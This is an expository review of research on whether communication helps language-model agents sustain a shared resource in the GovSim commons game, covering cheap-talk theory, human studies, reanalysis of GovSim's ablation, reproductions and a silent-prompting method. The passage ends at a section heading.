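# Communication and cooperation among language-model agents in shared-resource games

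## The shared-resource game and what a message could change in it

A large language model is a program that continues text. It becomes an agent when a second program repeatedly gives it a description of a situation and a record of earlier events, extracts a decision from its reply, and carries out that decision. When several agents share a stock of fish, grass or clean water, they face a problem that economists and ecologists have long studied among people. Each user gains by taking more, but if they all do, the stock disappears. Garrett Hardin made this problem famous in 1968 as the tragedy of the commons. Elinor Ostrom later described communities that escaped it with rules they made themselves.

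In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had language models play a shared-resource game. They describe their simulation, GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), as the first platform of its kind for language-model agents. The agents can talk after every harvest, and what that talk could change depends on the rules of the game.

### The rules of the fishery

GovSim has three scenarios with equivalent arithmetic: fishermen on a lake, shepherds on a pasture, and factory owners on a river. The fishery is the easiest to follow. Five agents, all running on the same model, fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons. A month goes like this:

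1. Each agent privately names a catch between 0 and 100 tons.
2. The simulator takes all five catches out of the lake at once. If the agents ask for more than there is, it hands out the fish ton by ton at random until either the fish or the unmet requests run out.
3. A moderator, who appears in the chat as the mayor, announces what each agent caught.
4. The agents hold an open discussion. Whoever speaks also picks the next speaker or ends the conversation, and afterwards each agent writes itself a note for later planning.
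5. The fish left in the lake double, up to the limit of 100 tons.

If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fish do not come back. A run lasts at most 12 months, but the agents do not know this. Their instructions contain no end date and give each agent the goal of optimizing income "in the long run over many months".

Because the first harvest comes before the first discussion, no message can affect it. Several of the weaker models that Piatti and colleagues tested, including Llama-3-8B and Claude 3 Haiku, never got past the first month in any scenario, so messages could not have prevented those failures.

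Piatti and colleagues write h(t) for the stock at the start of month t and g for the growth factor, which is 2. The sustainability threshold is the largest total harvest that leaves next month's stock no smaller than this month's:

f(t) = max { x : g · (h(t) − x) ≥ h(t) }

With g = 2 the condition reduces to x ≤ h(t)/2, so the group can take up to half of the stock. That is 50 tons from a full lake, or 10 per agent, and 40 tons from a lake holding 80, or 8 per agent. A group that starts with a full lake and takes half the stock each month catches 600 tons in 12 months, or 120 per agent. If the group empties the lake in the first month, each agent gets 20 tons and nothing afterwards.

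Survival time is the last month in which the stock still exceeds 5 tons, m = max { t : h(t) > 5 }, and the survival rate is the share of runs with m = 12. Over-usage is the percentage of individual harvest decisions that exceed the threshold:

o = Σᵢ Σₜ 1[ rᵢ(t) > f(t) ] / (n · m)

Here rᵢ(t) is the catch of agent i in month t, n is the number of agents, and the bracket equals 1 whenever the inequality holds. The threshold f(t) is a total for the group, but the formula compares it with a single agent's catch. If the formula is taken literally, five agents can each take 20 tons from a full lake and destroy it without a violation, because no single catch exceeds 50. The natural fix is to compare each catch with an equal share of the threshold, f(t)/5, and one of GovSim's prompts for the river scenario uses the per-agent figure of 10.

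Over-usage also measures the share of decisions that take too much, not the number of tons taken. Llama-3-8B scored 20% even though it ruined every resource immediately, while Qwen-110B scored 47% but lasted 4.5 months on average. Over-usage can therefore only be interpreted alongside survival time.

### What an agent gains by taking more

Suppose the lake is full, four agents take 10 tons each and the fifth takes 20. The total is 60, so 40 tons remain and the lake grows back to 80. To restore it to 100, the group has to leave 50 tons in the water the next month, so it can catch only 30 instead of the 50 it could have taken from a full lake. If the five agents share that reduction equally, each catches 6 tons instead of 10.

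| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Total | Compared with 10 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent who takes 20 | 20 | 6 | 26 | +6 |
| Each of the other four | 10 | 6 | 16 | −4 |
| Whole group | 60 | 30 | 90 | −10 |

As long as no more than 50 tons stay in the lake, each ton an agent leaves there becomes two tons next month. Beyond 50 tons, the cap cancels the growth. An equal fifth of two tons is 0.4, so the agent gives up 1 ton and gets 0.4 back, while the group gets 2. This makes the fishery a social dilemma, a game in which each agent gains by taking more but all lose if everyone does so.

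How much the cheater gains overall depends on what the others do next. If the group never rebuilds the stock and settles at 80 tons, everyone's sustainable catch drops from 10 tons a month to 8, so the cheater loses the 10 extra tons over five months.

The standard laboratory version of the dilemma is the public goods game. Each member of a group receives some money and divides it between a private account and a public one. The experimenter multiplies the money in the public account and splits it equally among all members, including those who paid in nothing. As Kurzban et al. (2001) describe it, each player earns most by investing everything privately, yet everyone would be better off if all contributed, and people in these experiments routinely do contribute something. Leaving fish in the lake corresponds to paying in. With five members and a multiplier of 2, a unit in the public account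 returns 0.4 units to its contributor, the same as in the fishery. But money in the laboratory game usually starts afresh each round, whereas the fish stock carries over, so early overfishing reduces later harvests and, if severe enough, ends them.

A known last round makes the temptation stronger. An agent that holds back gains 0.4 tons from the next month's harvest, but no harvest follows the last month, so fish left in the water then are worth nothing to anybody. Agents who expect a scramble in month 12 also have little reason to hold back in month 11, since their restraint can no longer encourage restraint from the others, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier month, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. GovSim avoids it by leaving the end date out of the instructions.

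### What theorists expect of cheap talk

Messages in GovSim are not binding. An agent can announce that it will catch 10 tons of fish and then catch 40, and the announcement does not directly change the fish stock. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk.

In the classic analysis, Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a sender knows something that a receiver does not, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender reports only the range in which the true value lies. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain this result with a job applicant who wants her employer to think she is slightly more able than she is. If the employer believed precise claims, or discounted them by a fixed amount, she would always exaggerate a bit more. If the employer attends only to coarse claims, even the smallest exaggeration may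 be too large to tempt her, because it would land her in a job she cannot do. Talk can be more precise when the two sides' interests are closer.

Agents in the fishery have little of this kind to reveal, since everyone knows the stock and the past catches, but they don't know what the others will do next. Farrell and Rabin treat talk about intentions separately and apply two tests to an announced plan. The plan is self-committing if speakers who expect to be believed have a reason to carry it out. It is self-signaling if speakers want to be believed only when they intend to carry it out.

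Their example of talk solving the problem is two colleagues who want to eat together and have three equally good restaurants to choose from. This is a coordination game because each does best by going where the other goes. When one of them says she is going to the second restaurant, her statement passes both tests. If her colleague believes her, he will go there, so she will want to go there too. She would also have no reason to name that restaurant if she were heading for another.

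Messages should not solve a one-shot social dilemma. Farrell and Rabin describe a joint project in which both partners get 7 if both work hard and 6 if both slack, while a slacker with a hard-working partner gets 8 and leaves the other with 5. A player scores higher by slacking whatever the partner does. A promise to work hard therefore fails both tests, because the speaker wants the partner to believe it whether or not it is true, and has no incentive to honour it. A single month of the fishery has the same structure. An agent would write "I will take 10 tons" whether it meant to take 10 or 60.

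Repetition can give even a selfish agent a reason to hold back, because taking too much now can reduce its future harvests. Suppose four of five agents each take 10 tons a month from a full lake as long as everyone keeps to 10, but take as much as they can once anyone exceeds that. Economists call this a trigger strategy. The fifth agent can also take 10 tons a month, or it can take the 60 tons the others leave and end the fishing at once. A smaller over-harvest does no better than taking all 60, because the agent would then have to compete with the others for what it left. If another month follows with probability p, taking 10 tons a month yields 10/(1 − p) tons on average. This equals 60 when p is 5/6, which means the agent expects the fishing to last six months. If it expects the fishing to last longer, even a purely selfish agent should keep to 10 tons, provided it expects the others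 to do so.

If instead an agent expects the other four to grab everything, it should grab too, since one agent cannot save a lake that four are emptying. Both patterns are self-sustaining, as are others in between, such as a quota of 8 tons or a mildly unequal division. Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2010), in *Communication, Commitment, and Deception in Social Dilemmas*, relied on the same property when they had strangers make public statements before an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has several equilibria because it has no fixed end. Since the group has to end up in one of these equilibria, the repeated dilemma begins to resemble a coordination problem, like choosing a restaurant together.

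Researchers disagree about how far the resemblance goes. Robert Aumann's example was the stag hunt, in which two hunters do best if both hunt stag, and a lone stag hunter catches nothing. In Farrell and Rabin's version, a hunter who goes for rabbits gets 8 if the other hunts stag and 7 if the other also hunts rabbits. He therefore wants the other to believe "I plan to hunt stag" even when it is false. The announcement is self-committing but not self-signaling, and Aumann concluded that it would achieve nothing. Farrell and Rabin accept that the argument has force but suspect that talk would still help a good deal. They see the same problem when one firm proposes to another that both cut output and punish any cheating, since a firm that plans to cheat also wants its rival to accept. Likewise, an agent that proposes 10 tons each wants the proposal accepted even if it plans to take more.

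Cheap-talk games always have an equilibrium in which everybody ignores all messages, though Farrell and Rabin think it absurd to expect this from players who share a language and have no reason to deceive. Disagreement over shares is a more serious obstacle. In *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, Farrell (1987) studied firms that each want to enter a market with room for only one, and found that even a small amount of conflict keeps cheap talk from coordinating them completely. In *Long Cheap Talk*, Aumann and Hart (2003) showed that a long conversation can achieve more than a single message. This is mildly encouraging for open group discussions like GovSim's, although their result concerns two players, one better informed than the other.

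### What a message could supply

In the theory, a message signals a plan or private knowledge. A real discussion among five fishermen includes several kinds of content, at least four of which could change the next harvest.

One thing a message can convey is factual information about the game. Players in a textbook game don't need this because they all know the rules and their consequences, but language models often fail to work out the consequences. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch in isolation, the models chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. An agent that has worked out that the group can sustainably catch at most half the stock can pass this on to four others that have not.

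A discussion can also produce a common quota. Agents who all know that the limit is 50 tons still have to settle how much each one takes. Ten tons each is the obvious split, and 8 each leaves a margin for error. In theory, talk is most likely to help with this kind of agreement, because it most resembles choosing a restaurant together. But a proposal adds little if every agent would have chosen 10 anyway.

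A promise goes further than a proposal because the speaker states what it will take. In strict theory, a promise is credible only to the extent that future harvests give the speaker a reason to keep it. But Farrell and Rabin note that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. Whether language models also lie less than the theory suggests is an empirical question.

The last is the reprimand, a complaint about a particular offender, which agents can make because the mayor reads out every catch by name. The complaint takes no fish away from anyone, but it can still change the offender's behavior by warning that the others will stop holding back, or because the model behind the offending agent responds to disapproval in its context much as it responds to other text.

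These kinds of message content are hard to separate once a game is over. Piatti and colleagues sorted the agents' utterances in GovSim into eight types, including information sharing, consensus seeking, persuasion and punishment. None of the types is for promises, so the counts don't measure how often agents committed to a particular catch.

### What experiments with people led researchers to expect

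After talking, human subjects cooperate far more than a model of pure self-interest predicts. Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, reviewed 35 years of prisoner's dilemma experiments and concluded that the model usually fails to match the results and is furthest off on the role of language in encouraging cooperation.

Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, used 45 effect sizes to compute the average effect of communication on cooperation. It was d = 1.01, where d is the difference between two group means in units of the standard deviation. If cooperation follows a bell curve, this puts the average participant who could communicate above about 84% of those who could not. Face-to-face discussion had an effect of 1.21, and written messages had an effect of 0.46, less than half the overall average. The effect was stronger in larger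 groups, and it did not differ significantly between talking before a repeated dilemma and talking during it. Language-model agents communicate in text, so the figure for written messages is the more sensible comparison for them.

The larger review by Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024), in *Institutions and cooperation*, covers 2,340 studies of prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. Of the structural features they compared, communication and sanctions (rewards and punishments) raised cooperation most. In the statistical appendix, *Supplementary Information for Institutions and Cooperation*, communication went with a larger rise in cooperation where players' interests conflicted more, the reverse of what cheap-talk theory would suggest. The coefficient for the interaction between communication and K, an index that is higher when there is less conflict, is −0.697 on a logit scale. This is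 weak evidence, because it compares different studies with one another and the interaction is no longer distinguishable from zero in two further models fitted to fewer studies, but it is still a reason to doubt that talk is useful only in coordination games. Cooperation was only slightly lower when players knew which round was last (−0.089 on the same scale, not marked as significant), a much weaker effect than backward induction would imply.

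These findings may not carry over to language models. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) state that neither theory nor evidence from humans settles what to expect of such agents, and their results illustrate this. They had pairs of small open models play ten rounds of four games, with or without a one-sentence message before each round. The agents switched their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them. The drop was 45.8 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma and 43.5 points in Harmony, a game with nothing to negotiate because cooperation is each player's best choice whatever the other does.

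The rate at which both players chose the first action, which is cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, also rose by at least 25 points in every game. Credible promises or the choice of an equilibrium can't easily explain a benefit that large in Harmony. Some of it may come simply from having relevant text in the prompt. The size of the effect is probably a poor guide to stronger models, since two of the four models in the study switched actions almost every round when they could not communicate.

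### Necessary, sufficient or helpful

Experimenters usually test the effect of messages with a communication ablation, in which they run the same game without messaging and compare the outcomes. How much this comparison can establish depends on the claim being tested.

Messages help if groups do better with them on average, with everything else equal. An ablation measures this directly. In GovSim's ablation, agents without discussion over-used the resource by 22%, which is evidence that messages help.

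The claim that messages are necessary means that no group preserves the resource without them. One silent group that lasts the full 12 months refutes this claim for that game and that model. Repeated failures by silent groups support it, but only weakly if there are few of them. Piatti and colleagues ran each simulation five times. Even if those runs are independent, five failures out of five are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true survival rate of up to 45%.

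The claim also depends on the rest of the set-up. One GovSim variant adds a universalization prompt, a line in each agent's memory about what happens to the resource if everyone takes more than the threshold. Another agent could have supplied the same fact in discussion. If groups with this line survive without communicating, they needed the fact, and a message is only one way to provide it.

Messages are sufficient to preserve the resource if every group that has them preserves it. One collapse in a group that can talk refutes this claim, and runs without messages are irrelevant to it. GovSim's standard condition included discussion, and GPT-4o, the best model in the original test, preserved the resource in 53.3% of its runs, so discussion was not sufficient for GPT-4o in 2024.

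Messages can also do damage, because agents might agree to take more than some of them would have taken otherwise. If five agents agree on 12 tons each per month and keep to it, they take 60 tons from a full lake in the first month, and the stock recovers to 80. They take another 60 in the second month, and it recovers to only 40. In the third month they empty the lake.

In GovSim, the mayor's report of the catches opens the group chat, and the agents write planning notes afterward. An experimenter who deletes the whole discussion phase removes an occasion for reflection along with the messages, and also removes the information about who took what unless the report is supplied some other way. Lorè and colleagues dealt with a related difficulty by replaying identical decisions with the partner's real message, with unrelated filler text, with the same filler presented as the partner's message,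 and with no message. A plain comparison of talking and silent groups has no such control, so the extra text may contribute to any difference between them, as may what the agents told each other.

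## The GovSim experiment with discussion switched off

The claim that language-model agents must talk to preserve a shared resource goes back to GovSim's communication ablation. Piatti and colleagues call communication "critical" for cooperation in their abstract, but the only result their main text gives in support is that over-usage rose by 22% when the agents could not talk. Their appendix reports how long each resource lasted without discussion. Those figures support a narrower claim and raise some doubt about the over-usage result.

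### Results with discussion

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models by their own count, from the GPT, Claude 3, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They ran each model five times in each of the three scenarios, for a total of 15 runs per model. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero, so repeated runs differed only through leftover randomness in the computing and in how the simulator shares out scarce fish. The spread between runs is therefore a poor guide to how much slightly rewording the prompts would change the results.

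GPT-4o did best, preserving the resource in 8 of its 15 runs (53.3%). Claude 3 Opus managed 7, GPT-4-turbo 6 and Qwen-110B 3. An older version of GPT-4 preserved the lake once, and no other model ever lasted the full 12 months. (The main results table has a row for "GPT-4", but its figures match the appendix's results for GPT-4-turbo.)

Results differed widely between scenarios, which the averages don't show. GPT-4o preserved the lake in all five runs, the pasture in one and the river in two. GPT-4-turbo also preserved the lake every time, but never the pasture. Claude 3 Opus preserved the pasture in four runs and the lake in three, but its agents used up the river's clean water in the first month of every run. The arithmetic is the same in all three scenarios, so the description of the task must account for much of the difference. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the lake scenario is easier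 because it involves a single quantity, fish, while the others link two, such as sheep and grass.

Groups that preserved the resource did not always use it fully. On the lake, GPT-4o's agents caught an average of 71 tons each over the year, out of a possible 120, while GPT-4-turbo's caught 109.

### Most models failed before they could talk

The agents harvest once before their first discussion, and for most models that harvest ended the game. Seven models lost the resource in the first month in all 15 runs: the three Llama 2 models, the two Llama 3 models, Mistral-7B and Claude 3 Haiku. Agents in these groups averaged 20 tons each. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B did little better, reaching a second month in only 3 of their 30 combined runs.

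Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, re-ran part of the experiment and attributed these early collapses mainly to the order of play. In their runs, groups typically failed when the first harvest took more than 70% of the stock. A group that takes 70 tons leaves 30, which grow back to 60. It then has to cut its total catch from 70 tons to 30 to keep the stock at 60.

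An obvious way to test whether talk would have helped these groups is to let the agents meet before they fish. Another experiment by Curvo and colleagues comes fairly close, since it keeps the lake alive long enough for a weak model to take part in a discussion. Five agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, took 20 tons each in the first month and emptied the lake. Curvo and colleagues then mixed GPT-4o-mini agents with agents running on DeepSeek-V3, a stronger open model:

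| DeepSeek-V3 agents | GPT-4o-mini agents | Average survival time (months) | Runs that lasted 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 12.0 | all |
| 3 | 2 | 6.3 | 1 of 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.0 | none |
| 1 | 4 | 1.3 | none |

With four DeepSeek-V3 agents in the group, the GPT-4o-mini agent still overfished in the first month, but the others left enough fish for a second month. After the discussion, the GPT-4o-mini agent cut its catch to a sustainable level. In a conversation that Curvo and colleagues reproduce, it accepts a DeepSeek-V3 agent's proposal of 10 tons each, provided everyone else keeps to it.

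This suggests that the order of play hides some of the benefit weaker models get from talking. The evidence is not conclusive, because the mixed groups were not also run without discussion, and the agent might have cut its catch after seeing the stock fall. A majority of stronger models also did not always preserve the fish stock. One GPT-4o-mini agent among four GPT-4-turbo agents also reduced its catch after talking, but that group lasted only 3.7 months on average.

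A model's opening move also depends on how the experimenter describes the task. Curvo and colleagues wrote a scenario with the same mathematical structure in which housemates must remove trash before it makes their home unlivable. Eight of the 11 models lasted all 12 months in every run, including five that had always failed in the fishery. Failing in the first month of the fishery therefore doesn't show that a model can't manage other shared problems of this kind.

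### Which models the ablation could include

Piatti and colleagues limited the ablation to the four models with a survival rate above 10% (GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Qwen-110B). This was sensible given the early collapses, but the result applies only to the models that did best when they could talk.

The selection also biases the comparison slightly in favour of talk. The figures for the talking groups come from the same default runs that Piatti and colleagues used to choose the models. A model picked for its high score probably owes part of that score to luck, and the silent runs did not get the same benefit. The bias is probably small, because the best of the excluded models preserved a resource in only 1 of its 15 runs.

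Some of the excluded models were tested with discussion. In the lake scenario, Claude 3 Sonnet lasted two months in every run, Qwen-72B lasted 3.4 months on average, and the older GPT-4 lasted 5.2. Discussion was not enough to prevent collapse with these models. It may still have delayed it, but Piatti and colleagues did not test them without discussion.

### What the silent agents could still see

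Piatti and colleagues write that they removed the agents' ability to communicate, but they don't list what else changed. They don't say whether the silent agents still got the mayor's report of each catch, which normally opens the discussion. They also don't say whether the prompt kept its usual lines telling the agents that they will learn each other's catches and be able to negotiate.

Even without the report, an agent could have inferred something about the group's total catch from its memory, which contains its own catch and the stock at the start of each month. If the lake falls from 100 tons to 80, the agent can work out that 40 tons were left before the fish doubled, so the group must have caught 60. If the lake returns to 100, the agent can conclude only that the group caught no more than 50. A silent group could therefore notice overfishing but not tell who was responsible, and some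 of the ablation's effect may come from this loss of information.

### How long the resource lasted without discussion

Piatti and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation of the survival time for the silent groups, but not the survival rate. These two figures are enough to work out how many runs lasted the full 12 months. For example, the silent Qwen-110B groups survived on the lake for 10.2 months on average, with a standard deviation of 3.60. The only five whole numbers up to 12 with that mean and standard deviation are 12, 12, 12, 12 and 3, so four of the five runs lasted all 12 months. The averages for Claude 3 Opus without discussion, such as 10.50 months, could not come from five runs but could come from six.

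The table gives the published averages for talking and silent groups, along with the number of runs that lasted 12 months. The counts for the silent groups come from this calculation.

| Scenario and model | Survival time, talking | Survival time, silent | Lasted 12 months, talking | Lasted 12 months, silent | Over-usage, talking | Over-usage, silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fishery** | | | | | | |
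| Qwen-110B | 6.6 | 10.2 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 28.51% | 25.67% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9.6 | 10.5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 6 | 18.79% | 38.89% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 | 12.0 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.51% | 11.33% |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.35% | 31.67% |
| **Pasture** | | | | | | |
| Qwen-110B | 3.2 | 4.4 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 56.55% | 25.33% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.2 | 2.3 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 6 | 9.86% | 79.17% |
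| GPT-4-turbo | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 35.11% | 73.67% |
| GPT-4o | 6.6 | 4.0 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 24.61% | 57.73% |
| **River** | | | | | | |
| Qwen-110B | 3.6 | 3.0 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 55.83% | 53.67% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.0 | 3.8 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 6 | 34.46% | 51.06% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5.8 | 2.8 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 11.39% | 38.00% |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 2.4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 7.57% | 54.00% |

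Switching off discussion did not shorten survival in the fishing scenario. Groups without discussion preserved the lake in 18 of 21 runs and groups with discussion in 15 of 20, a difference too small to suggest that discussion did harm. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o preserved the lake in every run without discussion, so communication was not necessary in this scenario, at least for these models.

The results look quite different for the pasture and the river, where groups that could talk preserved the resource in 9 of 40 runs and silent groups in none of 42. The clearest case is Claude 3 Opus on the pasture, which succeeded in four of five runs with discussion and none of six without it. If discussion made no difference, a split that lopsided would occur about 1.5% of the time, but this is the most striking of 12 comparisons. GPT-4o's survival time on the river fell from 9.2 months to 2.4 without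 discussion, which is also hard to attribute to chance.

Without discussion, average survival time across all 12 combinations of model and scenario fell from 6.8 months to 5.9. Piatti and colleagues report a p-value of just under 0.109 for this drop, so it is not significant by the usual standard. Groups without discussion lasted longer in five combinations, groups with it lasted longer in five, and the other two combinations tied at 12 months. The average catch per agent fell by 4 units, and efficiency, the group's catch as a share of the largest sustainable catch, fell by 4 points. Neither change was close to significant (p just under 0.4). The two significant changes were the rise in over-usage and a 4% fall in equality, a measure of how evenly the agents shared the harvest.

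The contrast between scenarios may have arisen because the models needed less help with the lake. In a separate test, Piatti and colleagues asked each model, acting alone, to choose a single harvest from stocks between 10 and 100. GPT-4o chose a sustainable amount in 53% of the fishing problems and 27% of the pasture problems. The rates were 35% and 13% for Claude 3 Opus, and 45% and 15% for Qwen-110B. Discussion may have helped most where the agents had not found a safe harvest by themselves. However, discussion did not improve Qwen-110B's results in the pasture scenario, so this can't be the whole explanation.

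### A difference that messages cannot explain

Claude 3 Opus's river results differed between the two versions in the first month, which is odd because no agent in either version had sent or received a message before the first harvest. With discussion enabled, its agents used up the clean water in the first month of all five runs. Without discussion, they lasted 3.8 months on average, and the published mean and standard deviation imply that at least five of the six runs got past the first month.

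If both versions gave the agents the same chance of surviving the first month, a gap this large would occur less than 2% of the time. It could still be a fluke, since it was picked out from many results. The two versions may also have differed in something besides the messages, such as the agents' instructions or how Anthropic's service behaved when Piatti and colleagues ran the silent version. The published description doesn't show which explanation is right, and a difference of this kind could have affected other entries in the table.

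### How much over-usage rose

Piatti and colleagues report in their introduction that removing discussion raised over-usage by 21%, but elsewhere they give 22%, with both figures meaning percentage points. Over-usage averaged across the 12 combinations is 23.6% with discussion and 45.0% without it, a difference of 21.4 points and a relative increase of about 90%. The 21% and 22% may come from two ways of averaging, since counting every run equally, with six silent runs for Claude 3 Opus, gives 21.9 points.

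Over-usage rose in nine of the 12 combinations and fell in the other three, all of which involved Qwen-110B. Piatti and colleagues report p < 0.001 from a t-test, but they don't say what they treated as an independent observation. Runs of the same model in the same scenario at temperature zero are far from independent. A paired test on the 12 differences gives a p-value of about 0.02, and even that overstates the evidence, because the 12 combinations involve only four models.

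The over-usage score also depends on what counts as a violation. The printed formula compares each agent's catch with the group's total threshold, but the software seems to compare it with one agent's share of that threshold. When Curvo and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini in the lake scenario, the five agents caught 20 tons each and scored 100% over-usage, although the printed formula would not count those catches as violations.

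Because over-usage is counted against a threshold for each agent, it can be high even when the resource is safe. Suppose two agents take 12 tons each from a full lake and three take 8. The total is 48 tons, so the lake refills completely, but two of the five decisions exceed 10 tons and over-usage is 40%. Something like this may have happened with GPT-4o, whose over-usage on the lake rose from 0.35% to 31.67% without discussion even though the lake survived every time. If so, the agents stopped dividing the catch evenly without discussion but still kept the total low enough.

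There is a more serious problem with the denominator. Five agents make 60 harvest decisions in 12 months, so five complete runs contain 300 decisions, and their average over-usage must be a multiple of one third of a percentage point. The lake results without discussion for GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo, 31.67% and 11.33%, fit this. Their results with discussion, 0.35% and 0.51%, do not, although all of those runs also lasted 12 months.

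The groups that collapsed in the first month show the same mismatch. With five decisions, the score must be a multiple of 20%, but Claude 3 Haiku scored 35.71%, or 5/14, in every run on the lake. One explanation is that the calculation for talking groups also counted entries that were not harvests, such as lines of conversation. If so, all five agents overfished and the correct score is 100%. The re-run by Curvo and colleagues gives this some support. Llama-3-70B scored 100% on the lake in their version and 39% in the original, even though it collapsed within two months in both.

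If this explanation is right, the published over-usage figures for the talking groups are too low and the 21-point gap is too large. Applying a correction as large as Claude 3 Haiku's to every talking group would eliminate the average gap. It would not eliminate the gap for GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo on the lake, where over-usage with discussion would still be only about 1%. The survival times are safer evidence because they do not depend on this calculation.

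### What the reproductions checked

Curvo and colleagues had about 70 hours of computing time, so they re-ran only the fishery, with three runs per set-up. They covered eight of the original models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Mistral-7B, and two models each from Llama 2 and Llama 3. They tested the claims that only the largest models preserve the resource and that the universalization prompt helps weaker ones.

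Both claims held up. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o preserved the lake in all three runs, and the other six models depleted it within two months. Some numbers closely match those in the original study; GPT-4o's agents again caught about 71 tons each. DeepSeek-V3, which was not in the original study, preserved the lake every time and caught 119.4 tons per agent, almost the maximum.

Curvo and colleagues did not repeat the communication ablation. They also left out Claude 3 Opus because of its cost and Qwen-110B because of its size, so they did not test half of the ablation's models at all. Their successful reproduction of GovSim is good evidence that the default fishery results are reliable, but it adds little support to the claim that communication is critical. The fishery is also the scenario in which the original groups did well without discussion, so repeating the ablation there would have missed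 the cases where discussion seemed to help.

Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, ran a second reproduction with newer and smaller open models. They tested three claims from the original paper, none about removing communication. Some small models, particularly DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, preserved the resource, contradicting the original finding that only the largest models can.

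The ablation used versions of GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus from February to May 2024. Their developers have since replaced them several times, so the size of the effect in those models is a weak basis for predicting how current models would behave. Newer models that get through the first harvest also allow a better test, because an experimenter no longer has to exclude most of the candidates before switching the discussion off.

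## Groups that last without messages and groups that collapse with them

The silent groups in GovSim's ablation preserved the lake in 18 of 21 runs, so the strongest models of 2024 could manage the easiest scenario without discussion. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger silent test on a newer model in *Theory of Scene*. The average time the resource lasted ranged from two months to ten, depending on a block of reasoning instructions in the prompt.

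### Silent GovSim on a newer model

Yuan and colleagues kept GovSim's arithmetic and its groups of five but removed both the discussion and the universalization prompt. All the agents ran on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from February 2026, and played 50 games of up to 12 months in each of the three scenarios. Each agent still saw the current stock and what every agent had taken in earlier months, so it could tell who was taking too much. It is unclear from the description of the original ablation whether its agents could do the same.

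The plainest instructions, a standard format called ReAct, are to reason about the situation and then take the most useful action. Groups given these instructions sustained the resource for only 3.2 months on average. The table compares them with groups given four other sets of instructions. Yuan and colleagues report survival as a percentage of the 12 months, but the table gives it in months.

| Instructions to each silent agent | Lake | Pasture | River | Average | Group's total harvest |
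|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason, then act (ReAct) | 5.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 155 |
| Predict the others, then respond (Classic ToM) | 7.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 207 |
| Test hypotheses about the others (HypMinds) | 9.7 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 262 |
| Reject arbitrary conventions (CFD) | 10.1 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 7.1 | 342 |
| Theory of Scene | 11.9 | 8.6 | 10.1 | 10.2 | 400 |

Theory of Scene, the method that Yuan and colleagues propose, is a fixed text at the end of the prompt. It takes the agent through five steps:

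1. Describe the current situation.
2. Decide whether everyone draws on the same resource or each agent already has its own part.
3. Decide whether the task requires the agents to act together, divide something up, or take turns.
4. Work out a division for the whole group.
5. Take the share that belongs to its own label, which in GovSim is a name from A0 to A4.

An agent that follows these steps on the lake concludes that everyone fishes the same stock and that each ton it takes is lost to the others. It therefore divides the sustainable harvest by five and takes 10 tons. The other four agents run on the same model and read the same text, so they usually reach the same answer, and the group ends up with a shared quota without anyone proposing it.

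This is strong evidence that groups on the lake don't need messages to last. The groups lasted 99.0% of the 12 months on average, a total shortfall of about six months across 50 games. At most six games can have ended early, so at least 44 lasted the full year.

However, the agents had shared guidance before the game began. The added text tells them that the others see the same situation and reason alike, so a rule based on that situation will lead everyone to the same division. This gives each agent a way to split the harvest and an assurance about the others, which they might otherwise need discussion to get.

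Both of the method's questions helped groups last longer. Without the question about ownership, average survival fell from 10.2 months to 7.0, because agents tended to divide the whole stock instead of the sustainable half. Without the question about the type of task, it fell to 8.1. Once a group had a rule, its agents hardly needed to know what the others had caught. When past catches were hidden, average survival was 9.8 months, statistically indistinguishable from 10.2.

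Yuan and colleagues also ran a 120-month version of the game in which the agents knew the end date. Backward induction predicts that agents will then show no restraint from the start, but in the lake scenario the Theory of Scene groups kept the stock at its maximum until the final months, then fished it out. They did worse in the other scenarios, where half of the groups had lost the pasture by month 12 and half had lost the river by month 28.

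A rule of equal shares can fail in large groups. Yuan and colleagues raised the number of agents to as many as 100 but kept the stock at 100 units. On the lake and the pasture, the Theory of Scene groups did as well with 20 agents as with five, and with 50 they still lasted more than half the year. With 100 agents the fair share is half a unit, but agents must name whole numbers, so the group can survive only if half the agents take one unit and the other half take nothing. A convention such as alternating months would solve this, and discussion is one way agents could agree on it.

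All of these GovSim results come from a single model. Yuan and colleagues also did not test a version with discussion, so the experiment cannot show whether discussion would have helped the ReAct groups as much as the added text did, or whether it would have helped the Theory of Scene groups further.

### Silent groups of up to 256

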